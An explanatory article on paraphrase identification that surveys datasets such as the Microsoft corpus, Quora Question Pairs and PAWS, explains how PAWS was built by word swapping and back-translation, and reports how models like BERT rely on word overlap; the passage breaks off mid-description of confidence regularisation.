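# Paraphrases as tests and training data for language understanding

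## What is a paraphrase, and why can it test understanding?

A paraphrase expresses the meaning of another sentence or passage in different words. Search engines, translation programs and question-answering systems have to treat different wordings of the same request alike, so recognising paraphrases is a practical problem in computing. Researchers also use paraphrases to test whether a program responds to meaning. Such a program should treat a sentence and its paraphrase alike, and distinguish both from a sentence that looks similar but means something different.

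*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a dataset of similarly worded sentence pairs, gives the example of someone searching for "flights from New York to Florida". Results for "flights to Florida from NYC" will satisfy that person, because the two phrases describe the same journeys. Results for "flights from Florida to New York" will be useless to them.

Word overlap, the share of words that two sentences have in common regardless of order, ranks these phrases the wrong way round. One common way to compute it is to divide the number of distinct words that occur in both sentences by the number that occur in either. The NYC phrase shares four words with the original (flights, from, to, Florida) out of seven, or 57%. The return journey shares six out of six, or 100%. A program that relied on overlap would therefore pick the return journey as the paraphrase. It might still do well on an ordinary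 test, because in most collections of sentence pairs, the pairs that share many words tend to be paraphrases. Overlap is a surface cue, a feature of the wording that predicts the right answer in a dataset without carrying the meaning.

Word overlap can also mislead in the other direction, because two paraphrases may share no words. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do". Wahle compares the task with ordinary conversation, where people restate a point in their own words to show that they have followed it. A program that only answers yes or no gives weaker evidence of understanding, since it could get half of its answers right by luck and many more by relying on word overlap.

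### How much sameness is enough

*A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (2009) describes paraphrase in logical terms, as entailment in both directions. One sentence entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", but the reverse does not hold. The two are therefore not paraphrases under this strict definition, though they may well be between neighbours who both know the dog.

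Few pairs of natural sentences meet the strict standard, and linguists mostly accept a looser one. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, use the term quasi-paraphrase for wordings with approximately the same meaning. They count "seat", "accommodate" and "cram in" as quasi-paraphrases in a sentence about a school bus holding 40 students, although "cram in" also sounds like a complaint. They list 25 operations that produce quasi-paraphrases, from swapping synonyms to changing the tense. One of them turns "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" into "Google bought YouTube", even though such talks can fail. Two annotators judged examples of each operation. They accepted 95% of the synonym swaps and 70% of the tense changes, but only 30% of the swaps between a device and the person operating it ("the pilot took off", "the plane took off"). Their agreement was 0.66 on the kappa scale,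 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The looseness also has a practical reason. When Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, collected sentence pairs from the news, they found that requiring each sentence to fully entail the other would have left them with pairs that were worded almost identically. They instead asked raters whether two sentences "mean the same thing" at a high level. A pair could pass even if only one sentence mentioned that a company's new head was his predecessor's longtime confidant. Raters agreed on 84% of pairs. Attempts to make the task more exact, for instance by adding a checkbox for one-way entailment, lowered agreement.

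*Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) measures the gap between the two definitions in a corpus annotated for both relations. 64% of the paraphrases entailed each other in both directions, 28% in only one direction, and 8% in neither. A "yes" label in a paraphrase dataset thus covers several relations, and which pairs get it depends on who wrote the annotation instructions. Some of the answers a dataset counts as model errors will be disagreements about what qualifies as a paraphrase. The flight phrases avoid this problem because no one would count a trip and its return as paraphrases.

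### The ordinary corpora

Dolan and Brockett's collection became the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus. They drew on 32,408 clusters of web news stories, kept sentence pairs of similar length with at least three words in common, and used a trained classifier to select likely paraphrases. Two raters then judged 5,801 pairs, and a third settled disagreements. The three-word rule rules out every pair like Wahle's, and Dolan and Brockett conceded that the excluded pairs were in many ways the most interesting.

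Quora Question Pairs comes from the question-and-answer site Quora. The Center for Data Innovation says the data was meant to help the site send users to questions that already had an answer. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "quora"* lists 404,290 pairs. According to Quora's release note, which the data catalogue Baselight reproduces, the first sample had far too many duplicates, so Quora added non-duplicates, including pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. Related questions rarely consist of the same words in another order. Zhang and colleagues found only about 1,000 pairs in the corpus with exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases.

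Lan, Qiu and colleagues (2017) built the Twitter URL corpus, described in *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases*, by following 22 English-language news accounts and gathering tweets that linked to the same article. They removed manual retweets, which are near-copies, and labeled each remaining pair by the majority vote of six paid raters. They didn't use a classifier to select candidates, so the wording varies far more than in the Microsoft corpus.

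The Semantic Textual Similarity datasets use a scale instead of yes-or-no labels. They come from a contest that ran every year from 2012 to 2017. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) selected 8,628 English pairs from the contest as a standing benchmark. The pairs come from news, captions and web forums. Human raters rate each pair from 0 (no shared meaning) to 5 (the same meaning), and a system's score is the correlation between its ratings and theirs.

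*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) included the Microsoft, Quora and similarity sets among its nine language tasks, which helped to make them standard. The table gives the size and balance of each corpus and, for two of them, the average word overlap that Peng, Weir and Weeds (2022) measured in *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders*.

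| Corpus | Pairs | Paraphrases | Overlap in paraphrases | Overlap in non-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 5,801 | 67% | 56% | 43% |
| Quora | 404,290 | 37% | – | – |
| Twitter URL | 51,524 | about 20% (test set) | 29% | 8% |
| Similarity benchmark | 8,628 | graded 0 to 5 | – | – |

In both corpora that Peng and colleagues measured, paraphrases share more words than non-paraphrases do. In the part of PAWS that uses Quora questions, the figures are 95% and 97%, so word overlap no longer helps identify paraphrases. Lan and colleagues had already tested how well overlap alone identifies them. They scored methods by F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true paraphrases found. On the Microsoft corpus, answering "yes" to everything scores 0.80. A simple statistical model that used only counts of shared words and short phrases reached 0.83,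 and so did a deep neural network designed for the task. On the Twitter pairs, answering "yes" to everything scored 0.33, the simple model 0.68 and the neural network 0.75. The network did better there, but the simple model achieved most of the improvement over 0.33 with no access to meaning.

### The models

The simplest model in this field is the bag of words. It represents a sentence as a list of its words, ignoring their order, and compares two sentences by comparing their lists. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" produce the same list, so training cannot teach the model to tell them apart. Even so, Cer and colleagues' bag-of-words baseline would have ranked 23rd among 44 entries in the 2017 similarity contest.

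BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is a neural network that first learns to fill in blanked-out words in a large body of ordinary text. It processes both sentences of a pair together and represents each word according to its position and the words around it, so in principle it can register which city is the origin. To turn BERT into a paraphrase detector, researchers fine-tune it, which means they train it further on labelled examples of the task, in this case sentence pairs marked as paraphrases or not. If word overlap is enough to classify nearly all of these examples correctly, nothing in the training pushes the network to learn anything subtler.

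A large language model is a much bigger network of the same family, trained to predict the next word of a text and then, usually, to follow instructions. It needs no fine-tuning for paraphrases, because a user can ask it whether two sentences are paraphrases, but the wording of the question determines which notion of paraphrase applies. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, asked a small Llama 3 model from Meta the question in several ways. On the Microsoft corpus, the model erred on 24% of pairs when the question used the word "paraphrases" and on 46% when it used "semantically equivalent". On 338 very similar pairs that Michail and colleagues had labelled more strictly, the result reversed, with 56% errors for "paraphrases" and 38% for "semantically equivalent". The model answered "yes" more often when asked about "paraphrases", which reduced its errors on Dolan and Brockett's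 generous labels and increased them on the strict ones. Neither wording's error rate alone is a fair measure of what the model can do.

### Two tests

A system can score well on an ordinary corpus because of overlap, so researchers began changing sentences in a controlled way and comparing the system's answers before and after.

An invariance test changes the wording of an input but keeps its meaning, so the model's answer should stay the same. If the answer changes, the model is reacting to wording when it should not. The term comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which adapted the idea from software testing and also counts typos and exchanged names as harmless changes. The test works without a known right answer, because it only compares the model's outputs with each other.

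A sensitivity test changes a text's meaning but keeps most of its wording, so the answer should change too. This catches a model whose answer stays the same. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts wrote such tests for ten datasets. In a task about the order of events, one sentence said that an astronaut's career progressed normally "once" NASA picked her, and they changed "once" to "before". The similarity contest contains an accidental example, the pair "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe". Human raters gave the pair 1.8 out of 5, while five leading systems gave it between 3.2 and 5.0.

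Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, call the two faults oversensitivity and overstability. They tested for overstability, partly because reliable paraphrases are hard to produce, since most edits to a sentence change its meaning. In one example, a paragraph about the quarterback Peyton Manning said that John Elway had won a Super Bowl at age 38. They added a sentence about a Jeff Dean who had worn a certain jersey number in the "Champ Bowl", and a system that had correctly named Elway as the 38-year-old switched to Dean. Across sixteen systems, added sentences of this kind cut the average score from 75% to 36%.

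Invariance tests and sensitivity tests are of little use without each other. A system that answers "same" to every pair passes every invariance test, because rewording a sentence never changes its answer. But it fails every sensitivity test, because it still answers "same" when the direction of the flight is reversed. A bag-of-words model also can't tell two sentences apart when they differ only in word order. A system with the opposite fault is just as easy to build. If it answers "same" only when two texts match letter for letter, it will detect every change of meaning but reject every paraphrase.

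Real models can both mistake different questions for paraphrases and miss true paraphrases. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a BERT model that they had fine-tuned on Quora questions and that scored 91% on the ordinary test. When two questions differed only in "before" and "after", as in whether it is unhealthy to eat before or after 10pm, the model wrongly treated them as duplicates in 98% of cases. When they paired a question with a light rewording of itself, such as one that opened with "Do you think", the model missed the match in 69% of cases. These tests are narrow, and several were produced from templates, so the percentages do not carry over to everyday questions. But they do show that the 91% score is not a measure of understanding. Passing would have been weaker evidence because, as Gardner and colleagues point out, such tests can expose a failure but cannot confirm that a model has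 the ability in general.

### Two ways to add training data

Each test has a counterpart in training. Data augmentation makes new training examples from existing ones, either by rewording them in ways that keep the label or by making small edits that change it. Suppose a program is learning to sort airline reviews, and one example, "This was a good flight", is labeled "positive". Augmentation can add "I enjoyed this flight" with the same label and "This was hardly a good flight" with the label "negative".

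Rewordings are the easier kind to mass-produce. A common method is back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence into another language and back. Zhang and colleagues translated through German, which moved the date in "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" to the front of the sentence. Back-translation can also change a sentence's meaning unintentionally, which is called meaning drift. The new sentence's label is then wrong, and the model trains on the error.

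With near-copies, it is hard to know whether an edit has changed the meaning. Swapping the names in "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" changes the question, but swapping them in "Is Nicole related to Heather?" does not. A program that could always tell the two cases apart would already have mastered the task, so Gardner and colleagues recommend that people write the edits that change the label and leave the easier ones to software.

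A paraphrase detector needs to train on both paraphrases and non-paraphrases that share most of their words. If all the added high-overlap pairs are paraphrases, training rewards reliance on word overlap even more than before. If all of them are non-paraphrases, the model can learn the opposite rule and reject any pair that looks too similar. Counting shared words stops helping only when high-overlap pairs come with both labels in fairly even numbers.

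## How was PAWS built so that shared words give no clue?

In the Quora corpus, four out of five question pairs with exactly the same words are paraphrases. Only about 200 pairs have the same words but different meanings, too few to teach a model that word order matters. Zhang and colleagues built PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) to supply more of them.

Adding non-paraphrases to a corpus can create a new clue, as seems to have happened with Quora's. *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that received no text, only three counts: how often each of the two questions occurs in the corpus, and how many questions the corpus pairs with both of them. It labelled 79.6% of test pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network that read the questions scored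 only three points higher. The counts probably work because the "related questions" Quora added to its first sample occur rarely, so a rare question signals a non-duplicate.

PAWS created both its paraphrases and its non-paraphrases by altering existing sentences from Quora and Wikipedia.

### Swapping words

Word swapping turns a sentence into a different one with exactly the same words. *Releasing PAWS and PAWS-X* (Zhang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of "why do bad things happen to good people", which becomes "why do good things happen to bad people".

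A program first tags each word with its part of speech. Here the tags are adverb, auxiliary, adjective, noun, verb, preposition, adjective, noun. Another program looks for the names of people, places and organisations. When it is more than 95% confident, it replaces the part of speech with a tag such as "location", so "New York" fills one slot. The sequence of tags serves as a template for the new sentence.

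Next, the program sorts the words by tag. The two adjective slots can take "bad" or "good", the two noun slots can take "things" or "people", and every other slot has a single candidate. The program may use each word only once, so the new sentence always has the same words as the old one. The adjectives and the nouns can each go in two orders, which gives four possible sentences: the original, one with the adjectives exchanged, and two odd ones with the nouns exchanged.

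The program fills the slots from left to right. After each slot, it scores the unfinished sentences with a language model, trained on a billion words of text, that estimates how probable a string of words is. It keeps only the 100 best beginnings, a procedure called beam search. When there are only four possible sentences, it keeps them all. But a sentence with six different nouns and three different adjectives has 720 × 6 = 4,320 arrangements, and scoring them all would take far longer. Zhang, Baldridge and He found that keeping 100 gave nearly the best possible result in most cases. The template narrows the search further, but it also rules out changes to the grammatical pattern, such as moving a date to the front.

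Of the finished sentences other than the original, the program picks the one with the highest score. It accepts this new sentence, s′, as a partner for the original, s, if

LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3.0

LM is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the language model assigns to the sentence. If the original scores −40, the new sentence must score at least −43. In natural logarithms, a gap of 3 allows the new sentence to be up to about 20 times less probable than the original. The researchers chose the threshold by hand to balance the quality of the sentences against their number.

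They also wrote rules that removed 99% of the pairs in which the program had only reordered a list, for example by changing "A and B" to "B and A". About 3% of the candidates passed all these filters. That left 16,280 pairs from Quora and 50,000 from Wikipedia.

### What the human raters did

The language model scored only how natural a sentence looked, so people had to judge whether the swap had changed the meaning.

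Annotators first read each new sentence without seeing the original, and accepted it, corrected it or rejected it. Most corrections were small, such as changing "a apple" to "an apple". The annotators rejected 12% of the Quora sentences and 5% of the Wikipedia ones. Some corrections turned the sentence back into the original, which produced a pair of identical sentences. The researchers deleted these pairs from the test material but kept them for training, where they make up about 8% of the pairs. Without them, a trained model would give low similarity scores to identical sentences, because so many near-copies in the training data are labelled "no".

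Five raters then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, taking about 24 seconds per judgment. By majority vote, 67% of the swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs were not paraphrases. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least four raters agreed. One rejected pair asked why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and why 21st-century music is so different from 20th-century music. Three raters judged that the questions differed in meaning and two judged that they were paraphrases. The disagreement is understandable, since the difference between two things is the same whichever is named first.

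This filter removed about 12% of the Quora pairs and 8% of the Wikipedia pairs. On the remaining pairs, an individual rater's answer matched the majority 95.8% of the time for Quora and 97.5% for Wikipedia. Since a four-to-one vote counts as 80% agreement and a unanimous vote as 100%, the raters must have been unanimous on about four in five of the Quora pairs and seven in eight of the Wikipedia pairs. PAWS avoids much of the dispute over what counts as a paraphrase by leaving out borderline cases, so a model's score on PAWS shows little about how it would handle such cases.

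Finally, the researchers randomly exchanged the two sentences within pairs. Otherwise the altered sentence would always have come second.

### Back-translation

Swapping alone would have made shared words a clue that two sentences differ in meaning, so Zhang and colleagues also used back-translation, which usually preserves meaning.

A translation program produced its five best German versions of a sentence, and another program produced the five best English versions of each. This gave up to 25 candidates, some of them identical. German caused more reordering than the other languages considered, and the translations were good. PAWS used this method only on Wikipedia sentences, because the translation programs did poorly on Quora questions and the Quora pairs were already more balanced.

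Ordinary back-translations can drift far from the original wording, so the researchers kept only those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. They multiplied each word's count in one sentence by its count in the other, added up the products, and divided the sum by the lengths of the two lists of counts, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. One accepted pair says that Erikson "formed" or "founded" the rock band Spooner with two fellow musicians. Each sentence has ten different words and they share nine, so the similarity is 9 / (√10 × √10) = 0.9, which means the filter allows at most one new word in a sentence of that length.

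Another measure, the inversion rate, captures changes in word order. If the two sentences are written one above the other, with a line joining each word to its counterpart, the inversion rate is the share of pairs of lines that cross. When a word occurs more than once, its first occurrence is joined to the first in the other sentence, the second to the second, and so on.

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights to Florida from New York" contain the same six words. If a line joins each word to its match in the other phrase, the six lines form 15 pairs. The lines for "from", "New" and "York" each cross the lines for "to" and "Florida", so six pairs cross, a rate of 6/15 = 0.4. In a six-line example from the original paper, nine of the 15 pairs cross, a rate of 0.6.

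The researchers sampled the back-translations so that at least half had a rate above 0.02. This threshold is low, since a ten-word sentence has 45 pairs of lines and one crossing is enough to exceed it. The other half could keep the original word order and differ only in a word or two, like the sentences about Erikson's band.

Back-translation with the similarity filter produced 26,897 pairs, and raters accepted 94.9% of them as paraphrases. In the other roughly 5%, the meaning had drifted. The rate of drift might well be different without the filter, because the filter removed every version that departed far from the original wording.

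### Recombining the pairs

If the two kinds of pairs had simply been pooled, pairs with exactly the same words would mostly have been non-paraphrases, and pairs with one or two new words would mostly have been paraphrases. For the Wikipedia part, the researchers reduced this pattern by combining sentences from the two methods.

Suppose that s₁ is "Flights from New York to Florida", that swapping turned it into s₂, "Flights from Florida to New York", and that back-translation turned it into s₁′, "Flights to Florida from New York". Raters have compared s₁ with each of the other two. A simple rule then supplies the label for s₂ and s₁′, which nobody has compared:

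- If both are paraphrases of s₁, they are paraphrases of each other.
- If exactly one of them is a paraphrase of s₁, they are not paraphrases of each other.
- If neither is, the label is unknown and the pair stays out.

Here s₁′ is a paraphrase of s₁ and s₂ is not, so the new pair gets the label "no". The rule for unknown cases is needed because two sentences can differ from a third in the same way and so mean the same as each other. The researchers applied the same reasoning to back-translations of s₂.

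The sentences in each new pair differ in more than one way. In one PAWS non-paraphrase, about a ship called the "Taunton Castle", the second sentence swaps the ports of Rio de Janeiro and Penang and also changes "October 31" to "31 October". Because this harmless rewording also appears in a non-paraphrase, it no longer reliably signals that two sentences are paraphrases.

The rule assumes that if one sentence paraphrases a second, and the second paraphrases a third, then the first also paraphrases the third. This is safe for strict equivalence but less safe for the looser kind that most raters accept, because two small differences can add up to a larger one. That is less likely here because so few words change in each sentence.

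### The finished dataset

PAWS has 108,463 human-labeled pairs, split into three sets. Developers use the training set to fit a model, the development set to compare versions of it, and the test set to compute the final score.

| Part | Pairs | Paraphrases | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 12,665 | 31.3% | 11,988 training, 677 development |
| Wikipedia | 65,401 | 44.2% | 49,401 training, 8,000 development, 8,000 test |
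| Extra swapped pairs from Wikipedia | 30,397 | 9.6% | all training |

The extra pairs come from sentences that had no back-translation to balance them. Across all three parts of PAWS, 33% of the pairs are paraphrases. Zhang and Yang describe the share as about half, which is roughly true only of the Wikipedia part. A model that always answers "no" would be right on 69% of the Quora pairs and 56% of the Wikipedia pairs, and these are the baselines for judging a model's accuracy.

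Adding the Quora part of PAWS to the original Quora corpus weakens the clue but does not remove it. Among question pairs with nearly the same words, the share of paraphrases falls from 80% to roughly 35%, so shared words go from being a good reason to answer "yes" to a weaker reason to answer "no". To do better than this clue allows, a model has to use word order.

Zhang and colleagues also released about 656,000 Wikipedia pairs that no one had checked. They labelled every swapped pair a non-paraphrase and every back-translated pair a paraphrase, then recombined them as before. Judging by the pairs that people did check, these labels are wrong for about 12% of swapped pairs and 5% of back-translated pairs. The researchers trained on the unchecked pairs first, then on the pairs with human labels.

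### PAWS in other languages

In *PAWS-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) extended the Wikipedia part to French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They translated existing pairs instead of repeating the whole procedure, which would have required good taggers and name recognisers in every language. This also gave them the same pairs in all seven languages, including English, so researchers can compare results across languages or test whether a German sentence paraphrases a Japanese one.

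Professional translators, all native speakers, worked on 4,000 pairs per language from the English development set. They skipped incomplete or ambiguous sentences, such as "It said that Easipower was", which removed less than 2% of the pairs. About half of the remaining 23,659 pairs were for development and half for testing. Paraphrases made up 44.0% of the development pairs and 45.4% of the test pairs. A translation program produced the 49,401 training pairs in each language.

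Translated pairs usually still have high word overlap. In one English pair, a man asks for a passport to return "to England through Scotland" in one sentence and "to Scotland through England" in the other. The dataset card for *PAWS-X* shows the French version, where he wants to go back "en Angleterre en passant par l'Écosse" in the first sentence and "en Écosse par l'Angleterre" in the second. Both French sentences name the same two countries but swap their roles.

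But each translator saw one sentence at a time, and the two sentences in a pair sometimes ended up with different versions of the same name. In a Chinese pair about the merger of two American scout councils, one sentence keeps "Four Rivers" in English and the other translates it. A German pair has "Slovak" in one sentence and "Slowake" in the other. No one rated the pairs again after translation, and they kept the labels of the English originals, so a translation that changed the meaning could leave a pair with the wrong label.

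Yang and colleagues tested three models. A bag-of-words model averaged at best 55.2% over the six languages, almost exactly the score from always answering "no". ESIM, an older neural network that reads each sentence in order before comparing the two, reached 63.9%. A version of BERT trained on text in 104 languages reached 87.2% after fine-tuning on the English pairs and all the machine translations. The table compares its accuracy after that training and after fine-tuning on the English pairs alone.

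| BERT's fine-tuning data | French | Spanish | German | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 85.2% | 86.0% | 82.2% | 75.8% | 70.5% | 71.7% |
| All seven languages | 90.8% | 90.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 83.1% | 83.9% |

What BERT learned from English pairs largely carried over to languages in which it had seen no labelled examples. This would be hard to explain if it had only memorised English phrases. The transfer was weaker for the three Asian languages. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because machine translation works less well for these languages and their grammar is further from that of English. But the experiment in the English-only row used no machine translation, so translation quality cannot explain the gap there. Grammar, inconsistent names and BERT's weaker knowledge of these languages remain possible causes.

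Developers of multilingual models still report results on these pairs, as in *ModernELECTRA* (2026). In *MrBERT* (2026), five multilingual models of about 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored between 89.5% and 92.3%. The largest model in *EuroBERT* (2025), with 2.1 billion parameters, averaged 93.0% over four of the languages. These scores are hard to compare exactly with those of 2019 because the training and the choice of languages differ, but the improvement looks modest.

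Mistakes in the dataset limit how much further scores can rise. In 2019 the best BERT model got 1,234 of the 2,000 test items right in all seven languages and 32 wrong in all seven. Yang and colleagues examined those 32 and found that most were very hard or ambiguous, and that some had wrong labels or faulty sentences from the original PAWS. In one pair labelled as having the same meaning, Thomas Wright Hill marries Sarah Lea in one sentence, and Sarah marries a man called "Lea Thomas Wright Hill" in the other.

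## What did PAWS reveal, and what did training on it repair?

In the paper that introduced PAWS, Zhang and colleagues tested six paraphrase identification models trained on the ordinary Quora corpus. All six labelled more than 83% of ordinary Quora pairs correctly, but none reached 40% on the Quora part of PAWS. BERT, the strongest of them, fell from 90.5% to 33.5%. They then added the 11,988 Quora-based training pairs from PAWS to the training data and retrained the models. BERT's score on PAWS rose to 85.0%, and it still scored 90.5% on ordinary questions.

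All six models are long outdated, but the researchers knew exactly which labelled pairs each one had learned from, which is seldom true of a large language model. The experiment can therefore help separate the effects of a model's design from those of its training data.

| Model | Quora | PAWS, trained on Quora only | PAWS, with PAWS pairs added | Ranking score on PAWS, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
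| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% | 27.1, 27.3 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% | 37.9, 52.3 |
| ESIM | 85.3% | 38.9% | 66.5% | 26.9, 48.1 |
| Decomposable attention | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% | 26.3, 51.1 |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% | 32.4, 77.8 |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% | 35.1, 83.1 |

### Reading the scores

Random guessing would score about 50%, so a model that scores 33.5% is consistently following a wrong rule. Here, the model answers "paraphrase" whenever two questions share their words. Always answering "paraphrase" would score 31.3%, the proportion of paraphrases in the whole Quora part of PAWS.

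The 677 development pairs used for the scores in the table seem to contain slightly fewer paraphrases. Peng and colleagues, who used the same set, put the non-paraphrases at about 70%. The percentages of paraphrases that their models found (32.46%, 24.08%, 50.26% and so on) all correspond to whole numbers out of 191, which suggests that 191 of the 677 pairs are paraphrases. If so, labeling every pair a paraphrase gives 28.2% accuracy, and labeling every pair a non-paraphrase gives 71.8%. The bag-of-words model, which scored 29.0%, must have labeled nearly every pair a paraphrase.

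Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, repeated the test with BERT and reported results for each label separately. Their model accepted 96.9% of the paraphrases but also 90.2% of the pairs with different meanings, so it was only slightly sensitive to the difference.

After the extra training, ESIM scored 66.5% and decomposable attention 67.4%, roughly double their earlier scores. Both are still below the 71.8% that a model would get by always answering "no", so much of the improvement could come from answering "no" more often.

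The ranking scores in the last column, which are areas under the precision-recall curve, help to settle this. The researchers ranked all pairs by how strongly the model favoured "paraphrase", then lowered the cut-off for a "yes" step by step and tracked what share of the accepted pairs were true paraphrases. A random ranking scores about 28, the percentage of paraphrases in the set, and a perfect ranking scores 100. ESIM's 48.1 and decomposable attention's 51.1 are well above 28, so both models had learned something that their accuracy does not show, while the bag of words had learned nothing.

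Decomposable attention is unlikely to have learned word order, because its design ignores order. It may have picked up on particular words instead. "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?" are paraphrases in the Quora corpus, and a model could learn that swaps around "vs" usually preserve meaning without tracking which city comes first.

### Which designs could learn word order

Decomposable attention matches each word in one sentence with the most similar words in the other, then combines the results. It represents a word the same way regardless of its position, so it cannot distinguish "flights from New York to Florida" from "flights from Florida to New York". A bag-of-words model has the same limitation.

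A BiLSTM reads a sentence word by word in both directions and keeps a summary of what it has read, so it represents "Florida" differently after "from" than after "to". But the BiLSTM in this experiment compressed each sentence into a single list of numbers before comparing the two, so it could not compare individual words across the sentences. ESIM had the same limitation, although it used extra layers for the final comparison. DIIN and BERT both represent words in context and compare them across the sentences. DIIN does this by comparing short phrases from the two sentences in a grid.

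A second experiment, on the Wikipedia part of PAWS, shows how much each property matters. The researchers trained the models on the 49,401 human-labelled pairs, either alone or after first training them on roughly 656,000 pairs labelled by a program.

| Model | Words in context | Words compared across sentences | Human labels only | Automatic labels first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | no | no | 55.8% | 55.6% |
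| Decomposable attention | no | yes | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| BiLSTM | yes | no | 71.1% | 80.8% |
| ESIM | yes | no | 67.2% | 81.9% |
| Decomposable attention with BiLSTM | yes | yes | 68.6% | 88.8% |
| DIIN | yes | yes | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| BERT | yes | yes | 90.4% | 91.9% |

The bag-of-words model scored 55.8% on the Wikipedia part of PAWS, no better than answering "no" every time, because 55.8% of the sentence pairs are non-paraphrases. This version of the model also counted pairs of neighbouring words, which gave it some information about word order, but such short sequences did not help.

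The cleanest comparison is between two versions of the decomposable attention model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its fixed word representations with those of a BiLSTM, its accuracy rose from 57.1% to 68.6%. Adding the automatically labelled pairs to the training data raised this to 88.8%, but the original version reached only 55.8% with the same data because it could not represent the difference between the sentences.

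Despite their errors, the automatic labels helped the weaker context-reading models most. ESIM gained almost 15 points, while BERT gained only 1.5. With these labels, DIIN and BERT finished within 0.1 points of each other, although DIIN has about 590,000 parameters and BERT has more than 100 million. The two models also made different mistakes. DIIN correctly labeled 280 of the 687 Wikipedia test pairs that BERT got wrong.

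### How many pairs, and how far the learning carries

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of PAWS pairs they added to the Quora data. With 6,000 pairs, the ranking scores of both BERT and DIIN rose from about 30 to 74, and they were still rising when all 11,988 pairs were added.

Training on the Quora-based PAWS pairs also helped with Wikipedia sentences, which suggests that models learned more than patterns specific to the PAWS questions. DIIN trained on ordinary Quora questions had a ranking score of 46.0 on the Wikipedia part, where a random ranking would score about 44. The Quora-based PAWS pairs raised this to 70.5, and the Wikipedia pairs raised it to 92.9.

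Transfer in the other direction was weaker at first. Training on Wikipedia pairs brought DIIN to 58.5 on the Quora part, compared with 77.8 after training on the Quora-based pairs. Adding the 30,397 extra swapped pairs from Wikipedia raised the score to 70.6, perhaps because the Quora part, like those pairs, consists entirely of swaps and contains mostly non-paraphrases. Training on everything gave the best results, 89.9 on the Quora part and 93.8 on Wikipedia. The ranking score on ordinary Quora pairs barely changed throughout.

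One pair from outside PAWS suggests that the benefits of training on PAWS may extend to other data, though a single pair is weak evidence. In one sentence, an office worker with a drinking problem "hit the bottle", and in the other, a drinking office manager hits a sales worker with a bottle. BERT classified the sentences as paraphrases after training on Quora alone, but not after training on PAWS as well.

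### Breaking the habit without PAWS pairs

Training on PAWS pairs requires someone to first notice that models rely too much on word overlap, then pay for labels that counteract it. Several groups therefore looked for ways to get more out of the ordinary Quora data.

That data does contain some counterexamples. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 247 non-paraphrases with identical words among 364,000 training pairs. Training BERT on Quora together with several collections of entailment examples raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9% with no loss on Quora. When they removed 228 of the counterexamples, PAWS accuracy fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random Quora pairs instead.

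Increasing model size or the amount of general training text made little difference. RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was trained on ten times as much text, scored 42.6% in its smaller version and 39.5% in its larger one. A copy of BERT trained without any general text scored 40.6%, more than the ordinary BERT. Below 50%, a score can rise because a model has become more skilled or because it applies its wrong rule less consistently, so the higher score does not show that this copy understood more.

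In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2021) found a way to pick out useful training pairs without knowing the surface cue in advance. They trained a simple bag-of-words model and recorded the pairs it never got right, or got right and later got wrong. Of about 384,000 training pairs, 71,116 were "forgettable" in this sense. In the whole corpus, average word overlap is 51% for paraphrases and 34% for non-paraphrases. Among the forgettable pairs, the averages are 48% and 49%, so overlap no longer helps distinguish the two.

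Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained BERT on the full corpus and then again on the forgettable pairs alone. Its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 48.8% on PAWS and fell from 90.9% to 89.0% on Quora. The larger version of XLNet, another pretrained network, improved from 48.4% to 65.2% on PAWS and lost 1.4 points on Quora. Both models still scored below the 71.8% that always answering "no" would achieve on PAWS. Because the paper reports only overall accuracy on PAWS, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from recognizing paraphrases more accurately and how much from answering "no" more often.

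Utama and colleagues tried to make BERT less confident on pairs that overlap alone can solve, a method called confidence regularisation. It has three steps:

- A small model that receives only measures of word overlap labels each training pair. The probability that it gives to the correct label is β.
- An ordinary BERT, called the teacher, also gives each label j a probability pⱼ.
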